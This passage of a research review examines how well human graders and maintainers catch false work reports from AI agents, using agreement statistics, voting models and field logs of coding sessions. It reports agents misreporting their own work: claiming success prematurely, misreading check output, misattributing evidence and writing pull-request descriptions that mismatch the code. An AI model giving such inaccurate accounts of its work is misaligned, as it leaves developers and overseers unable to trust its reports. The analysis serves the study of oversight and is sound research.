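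Part of this probably came from how the programmers tested programs. The training reward, which checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts. It predicted those verdicts better than whether the program was actually correct, and almost as well as another programmer's verdict did. If everyone tries only small inputs, everyone will accept a program that fails only on large ones. But if the result of those two tests had been the only link between two programmers' verdicts, the correlation between them would have been only about 0.35, so the programmers must have shared other cues as well.

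These figures don't prove that the programs misled everyone in the same way. The comparison counts each program as either right or wrong, so one that fails a single test out of 34 is wrong, just like one that crashes immediately. Programmers who all accept the first and reject the second are responding sensibly to how bad each program is, and this raises their agreement with each other more than their agreement with the truth. Errors in the benchmark's tests would also lower the 0.49. A correlation treats false acceptances and false rejections alike, so it doesn't show how many of the shared errors were false acceptances.

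The programmers judged code without a written argument in its favor, but graders of an agent's work usually all read the same report, so they share one more influence.

### Agreement depends on the question

Graders agree more when the question is concrete. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two AI researchers labelled 185 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. They agreed well on which runs to label "loop", but much less on which to label "other". Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found a wider gap in *Read and Ignore*. They gave agents folders of public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables, and mostly vague instructions. Seven practitioners with doctorates then rated a sample of the runs.

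| Question | Whose labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of action did the agent take? (Kozachek and Srivastava, citing earlier work) | Four people | 0.88 |
| Does the closing message claim success? (Advani) | Human labels and lists of phrases | 0.86 |
| Does the label "loop" apply? (*LocalLSTC*) | Two people | 0.79 |
| Which kind of unfaithful claim is this? (Yang and colleagues) | Two people | 0.76 on average |
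| Does the label "other" apply? (*LocalLSTC*) | Two people | 0.47 |
| How substantive is the agent's work? (Kozachek and Srivastava) | Two people per run | 0.36 |
| How should the run be rated on system security? (Kozachek and Srivastava) | Two people per run | 0.12 |

The first figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders.

The kappa of 0.86 compares human labels for 200 failed runs with the labels that Advani obtained from phrase lists, so it doesn't show that two people agree. The labels matched in 91.5% of cases. The sample excluded runs that the phrase lists had labeled "ambiguous", but the human label was "ambiguous" in 11 of the 17 mismatches. With that sample and those matches, kappa can't be higher than about 0.84, so the published value seems slightly too high. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, had a kappa of 0.71 with the human labels.

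The average of 0.76 from Yang and colleagues is for agreement between two researchers, with values from 0.66 to 0.93 across the eleven kinds of claim. But the agents had already admitted, when a user objected, that these claims were wrong or unsupported. The researchers were classifying known errors, which may be easier than noticing them. For the 435 reports behind the paper's 37% base rate, one researcher assigned the labels and another verified them. This can correct mistakes, but it doesn't produce two independent verdicts to compare.

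The two lowest values are uncertain because only 59 runs received two ratings. Still, the low agreement on substance led Kozachek and Srivastava to check the agents' files against the records instead of relying on ratings of quality. A program can check whether the figures in a budget summary match the budget even when people disagree about whether the summary is substantial.

Graders may also find it harder to be consistent about how an agent worked than about its result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, automated verifiers agreed with people less about the agent's process than about the outcome. The researchers attribute this to the process being more subjective. Work reports contain both kinds of claim, so two graders may agree on whether a file exists but not on whether the agent "reviewed it thoroughly".

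### How consistent experts are

Even experts with plenty of time often disagree about the quality of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, had professionals compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The comparisons were blind, although style sometimes revealed which work was a model's, and each took more than an hour on average.

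A grader's score was 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 if they called a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so they half agreed if one called a tie and the other had a preference. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Without ties, 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 if the experts had preferred each side equally often, and about 0.30 if they had preferred one side 70% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa, because it is less suited to ordered scores.

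Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a human's. Experts may therefore agree less as models improve. But experts also agree more often by chance when one side nearly always wins, which could explain part of the pattern.

If every comparison had one right answer and there were no ties, a 29% disagreement rate would mean an average error rate of at least 15%. But the experts also considered style and format, so two of them could disagree without either being wrong. The 29% figure measures how much expert preferences vary and can't be converted into a false acceptance rate for work reports.

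METR's study of code maintainers is another measure of expert consistency. The maintainers accepted 32 (68%) of the 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and asked for revisions to the other 15.

These 15 rejections are disagreements with an earlier decision to merge. METR included no human-written changes that the projects had turned down, so the comparison can't show how often a previously rejected change would be accepted. Kappa would not help, because when one side has accepted everything, expected agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero whatever the percentage of agreement.

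Many of the rejections seem to have been close calls. On average, the maintainers rated the merged human changes 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Two maintainers could therefore see the same strengths and faults in a change but set different thresholds for accepting it. Seeing the same problem several times doesn't appear to have made the maintainers stricter or more lenient.

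### Correcting for good work that experts reject

If maintainers reject 32% of good human work, some of their rejections of AI work are weak evidence about the AI. METR corrects for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by the acceptance rate for human ones. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the corrected acceptance rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, and the rejection rate falls from 66% to 50%.

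The correction greatly changes the study's main result. Before the correction, the models' average score was 34.9 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests, and afterward it was 24.2 points lower. These figures imply that maintainers rejected about 60% of the changes that had passed the tests, or about 42% after the correction. METR describes the corrected rate as roughly half.

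Dividing by the human baseline is right only if maintainers never accept bad work. Let *A* be the share of AI changes they accept, *h* the share of good changes they accept and *f* the share of bad changes they accept. The share of AI changes that are really good is then

(*A* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

With *A* at 34% and *h* at 68%, this gives 50% if maintainers accept no bad changes (*f* = 0), 41% if they accept one in ten, and 29% if they accept one in five. METR's data can't show which estimate is closest, because the human changes were presumably good and so don't show how often maintainers accept bad ones.

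The baseline is also uncertain. With 47 changes, the 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates for the gap don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accepted some of the human changes because they recognised them as already merged, the baseline is too high and the correction too small. The correction is too large if maintainers rightly rejected some of those changes because they no longer meet the projects' standards.

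A study of work reports could use the same method. If researchers include reports they have carefully verified as true, the share that graders reject shows how often graders distrust true reports. To use the full formula, researchers also need reports they know to be false.

### What another grader adds

Suppose three graders each accept 40% of false reports, make their errors independently, and decide by majority vote. A false report is accepted if all three graders accept it (0.4³ = 6.4%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8%). Together they accept about 35% of false reports, only five points lower than the rate for one grader.

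The vote helps true reports more, cutting the false rejection rate from 10% to 3%. As a result, d-prime rises from 1.5 to 2.3, but the group remains lenient. If the organisation required all three graders to accept a report, it would let through only 6% of false reports but reject 27% of true ones.

A majority vote accepts more false reports than a single grader does when each grader accepts more than half of them. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, graders accepted 65% of wrong answers after one kind of training. If three graders accepted each wrong answer independently at that rate, their majority would accept 72%.

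Graders can share errors in different ways. They may rely on the same cue, such as a quoted test result, and so reach the same verdict on most reports. The middle column of the next table assumes that they reach the same verdict on four false reports in five and judge the rest independently. Alternatively, every grader may accept some of the same false reports. The last column assumes that they all accept the same 30% of false reports, and that each grader independently accepts one in seven of the others. In every column, a single grader accepts 40% of false reports.

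| Graders voting | Independent errors | Same verdict on four reports in five | 30% of false reports fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 39% | 34% |
| 9 | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| 25 | 15% | 35% | 30% |

When graders usually reach the same verdict, adding a second and third grader reduces false acceptances by only one percentage point. Even requiring all three to accept would lower the rate only to 33%, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. When every grader wrongly accepts certain reports, three graders reduce false acceptances slightly more than they would with independent errors, because they seldom make the same mistake on the remaining reports. But adding more graders hardly lowers the rate further, and no number of graders can bring it below 30%.

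The correlations from Wen and colleagues allow a rough estimate for real people. If *n* programmers judge the same program, the average of their verdicts should have a correlation with the truth of

0.49 / √[(1 + 0.63(*n* − 1)) / *n*].

This gives 0.56 for three programmers and never exceeds 0.62, no matter how many programmers are added. If their errors were independent, three programmers would reach 0.70, and a large enough group would approach 1.

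A second grader is most useful when they rely on different evidence from the first. Two people who read the same report and look at the same screenshot can be misled by the same things. They are less likely to make the same mistakes if one of them opens the finished work before reading the report, or runs a test that the agent didn't choose.

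## Records from coding agents in use

The transcripts of real coding sessions come from developers working on their own projects. Unlike participants in an experiment, these developers may suffer the consequences if they believe a false report. The transcripts also cover thousands of sessions, whereas the controlled Magentic-UI study had only 24 verdicts on wrong answers for each interface.

Their main defect is that an error nobody noticed leaves no complaint. A developer who believes a false report usually just moves on to the next request, as does one who rightly believes a true report. Suppose an agent writes *N* reports, and let *s* be the share of noticed errors that developers mention. With *b* for the base rate and *a* for the false acceptance rate, the number of complaints is

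*N* × *b* × (1 − *a*) × *s*.

If 370 of 1,000 reports are false, and developers accept 40% of the false ones and complain about half of the ones they catch, they will make 111 complaints. If they become less careful and accept 70%, complaints will fall to about 56, although the agent is no more reliable. Fewer complaints can therefore mean better agents or less careful developers.

### Complaints about false reports

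Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers in these sessions used agents either in a code editor, such as Cursor, or from the command line, such as Claude Code. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of these episodes because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

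In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer's next message contained a database error caused by the absence of a column that the feature needed.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the false-report rates from benchmarks. The share can also rise without the agent's reports getting worse, if the agent makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't by itself show that reports got worse. Complaints of all kinds became rarer over that period, by about 12 per 100 user messages according to the fitted trend.

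The growth in misreporting's share of complaints may also come from a change in how people use agents. Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of complaints in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editor sessions, and command-line sessions were more common later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

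Developers made about 5 complaints per 100 messages at the command line and 13 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the share of complaints that were about misreporting gives roughly 1.4 misreporting complaints per 100 messages at the command line and 2.7 in editors. Command-line agents may report more accurately, or their users, who tend to hand over larger tasks, may check less, and the complaints alone can't show which.

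### Claims that agents admitted were wrong

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations of misreporting and went back to the original transcripts, which come from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions that developers agreed to make public. They kept a case only if the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them, the records didn't establish what had happened, and the researchers sorted the other 339 into four categories.

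| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", based on output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as a fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |

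The most common overstatement (110 claims) was calling work complete when a required part was missing. In 71 claims, the program didn't work under some condition that the claim covered. In 56, the agent inferred from an edit or a limited test that something worked, when the edit or test didn't establish that. A few claims belong to more than one category.

Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had been updating a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project's code that its maintainers can accept or reject. The agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it uploaded the result to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, which the pull request was tracking. A grader who reran the tests would have seen them pass. The user noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts.

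A developer who complains about a report may have believed it at first. In one session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung. The user may well have believed the report until then. If so, the complaint followed a false acceptance.

The collection is also more likely to include errors that cause visible failures. A user soon learns that a plugin doesn't start, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for a bug that has since disappeared. The requirement that the agent admit the error excludes cases where it talked the user out of a correct objection. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the errors that users noticed and agents admitted, and overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

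### What a challenged claim costs

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 cases from the first disputed report to the last activity that dealt with the problem.

| | Average | Median | Exceeded in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool calls. It leaves out the gaps between an agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer may be reading, thinking or testing, so it doesn't measure human labour. It also includes work that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly. If the agent with the pull request had admitted that it hadn't finished, somebody would still have had to send the change to the right place.

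Some users challenged a claim when they read it and others only after acting on it, so the 12.71 minutes also mixes time lost to found errors with time lost to missed ones, which Lijo's model separates. The figure excludes errors that nobody traced back to a report, and these may be the most damaging.

Users were also annoyed more often in these cases. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classed 40.28% of user messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Excluding users' first challenges, the figure was still 30.71%. Broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it truthfully, so the false reports don't account for the whole difference.

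### Why the logs give no detection rate

The 37% base rate comes from a separate part of the work that didn't depend on complaints. Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, which gave 435 usable reports. They labeled each report by comparing it with the conversation and tool records up to that point. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

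At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained several unfaithful claims. The 95% interval for this rate, counting only sampling error, is about 33% to 42%. Individual claims were unfaithful less often. The researchers later tested an automatic detector on 2,356 labelled claims, and the detector's published scores imply that about 480 of the claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

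Yang and colleagues don't report how many users objected to the 162 reports. Reading what followed each report and counting the users who objected would have given a field estimate of how often developers challenge false reports.

The complaints can't give a reliable estimate of the share of unfaithful reports that developers challenged, because the estimate depends on the average number of reports per session, which Yang and colleagues don't give. The collection used by Tang and colleagues contains 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. If each session had produced one report and 37.24% of the reports were unfaithful, there would be about 2,150 unfaithful reports, and the 1,221 complaints would suggest that developers challenged 57% of them. With five reports per session, the same calculation gives 11%.

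Even with that average, the division would be unsound for several reasons:

- The complaints concern particular claims or problems, while the 162 counts whole reports, many of which contain several unfaithful claims.
- The researchers labelled claims by comparing them with the records, and some of what they flagged may be true but unsupported, or too trivial for a developer to mention.
- The random sample excluded sessions that the researchers had already used to develop their method, along with related sessions. Since that earlier work relied on challenged reports, such reports are probably too rare in the sample.

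Following the 162 reports forward would avoid these problems, but a developer who says nothing may have missed the error, fixed it by hand or abandoned the project. The share of reports that developers challenged would therefore be a minimum for the share whose errors they eventually noticed.

The detector gives some indirect evidence of how hard the errors were to find. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the records that preceded it. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those the researchers had labelled. When they guided it with their categories of error, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The records often contained enough evidence to expose the error, but the model missed many errors when given only a general request to look for them. However, the labels cover only claims that the records could settle, and a language model doesn't read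 a long record the way a hurried developer would.

All these transcripts come from developers who chose to publish their sessions. They include no company code. Sessions whose output the developer threw away may have left no log, so some of the worst failures may also be missing.

### Pull requests that don't match their descriptions

Agents also open pull requests and write the descriptions, which serve as work reports for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that the description poorly matched the code in 406 of them (1.7%). Maintainers merged 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

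This result looks like evidence that reviewers catch false descriptions, but a single agent accounts for much of the difference.

| | Merged, description matches | Merged, description doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| The other four (calculated) | 82% | 62% |

Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

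Some mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes, and to look for "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent describes a change but never makes it, a maintainer can close the empty pull request without comparing the description with any code. Mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42 compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 compared with 0.64), so there is no sign that reviewers studied them especially closely.

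The link between mismatched descriptions and lower acceptance remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But a bad agent run may produce both poor code and an inaccurate description, and a reviewer may reject the code without noticing that the description is wrong. Researchers would have to find objections to the mismatch in the discussion, or give reviewers the same code with accurate and inaccurate descriptions, to show that reviewers spotted it.

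The 28.3% figure is also not a false acceptance rate, because a maintainer who has read the code may be right to merge it even if the description leaves out some changes. In a wider set of 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests, 22.0% of the descriptions left out changes that the agent had made, though the most common problem (45.4%) was a description of changes that it hadn't made.

Gong and colleagues got 1.7%, far below the 37% of Yang and colleagues, partly because they used a much cruder test. They computed a score from three signs: whether the length of the description suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the types of file that the description mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. This score can't show whether a sentence like "this fixes the login error" is true. Among 600 pull requests that they also labelled by hand, the score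 flagged 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged weren't clear mismatches.

### What acceptance rates can and can't show

Acceptance rates are easy to collect because GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, records whether maintainers merged a pull request. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers wrote without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Only 42% of the human pull requests came from the same weeks as the agent's, and maintainers merged 87.0% of those. The gap of about three points between that rate and the agent's could easily be due to chance.

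An acceptance rate also depends on how many of the pull requests are bad. With *r* again for the false rejection rate, the share of pull requests that maintainers accept is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) + *ba*.

Suppose maintainers reject one good pull request in ten. If 10% of the agent's pull requests are bad, an acceptance rate of 83.8% means that maintainers accept 28% of the bad ones. If 30% are bad, the same rate means that they accept 69%. The acceptance rate alone therefore can't show whether maintainers review carefully.

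Rejections are also hard to interpret. Maintainers closed 59 of the 92 rejected agent pull requests without explanation. The most common reason Watanabe and colleagues could identify was that the project had adopted another solution, and five pull requests had existed only to trigger automatic checks. The person who ran the agent could also discard poor work before opening a pull request, so the figures leave out an earlier round of grading. Maintainers' standards vary too. METR found that maintainers turned down some human-written changes that their own projects had merged.

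The revisions provide better evidence that people find errors. Of the 475 agent pull requests that maintainers merged, 214 changed between submission and merging, and 102 of those changes included bug fixes. So in about a fifth of the merged pull requests, somebody found a bug after the agent had submitted its work. Claude was a co-author in 41% of the revised pull requests, so people were not always working alone when they found the bugs. The number of bugs that stayed in the merged code is unknown.

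### What reviewers say they require

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 software practitioners how they treat pull requests written mainly by AI. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. The next table gives the share who said they would probably accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
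|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest difference is for restructuring, where the main claim is that nothing else has changed. Passing tests can't fully confirm this, so extra caution is sensible. But the questionnaire may have exaggerated the differences, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

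Only 19.2% of respondents said they apply the same entry criteria whoever wrote the code. Two-thirds want an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they review it, and 64.9% are more likely to postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description. Of the 200 people who described a change in their habits, 62.5% said they now check more actively, such as by running the code themselves.

These answers suggest that the respondents are cautious, but they don't show how accurately the respondents grade. Rahman and colleagues gave them no code to judge, and under pressure people may check less than they say they do. A reviewer who demands an explanation from every contributor can still believe a false one.

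An agent can easily meet some of these requirements even when its work is wrong. The descriptions that Watanabe and colleagues collected had a median length of 355 words when Claude Code was involved and 56 when it wasn't. Length doesn't make a description specific, but an agent that can write 355 words can probably avoid sounding vague. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation instead of the source accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. The respondents want an explanation from somebody who understands the change and takes responsibility for it, but a reviewer who sees only the text may not be able to tell whether anyone does.
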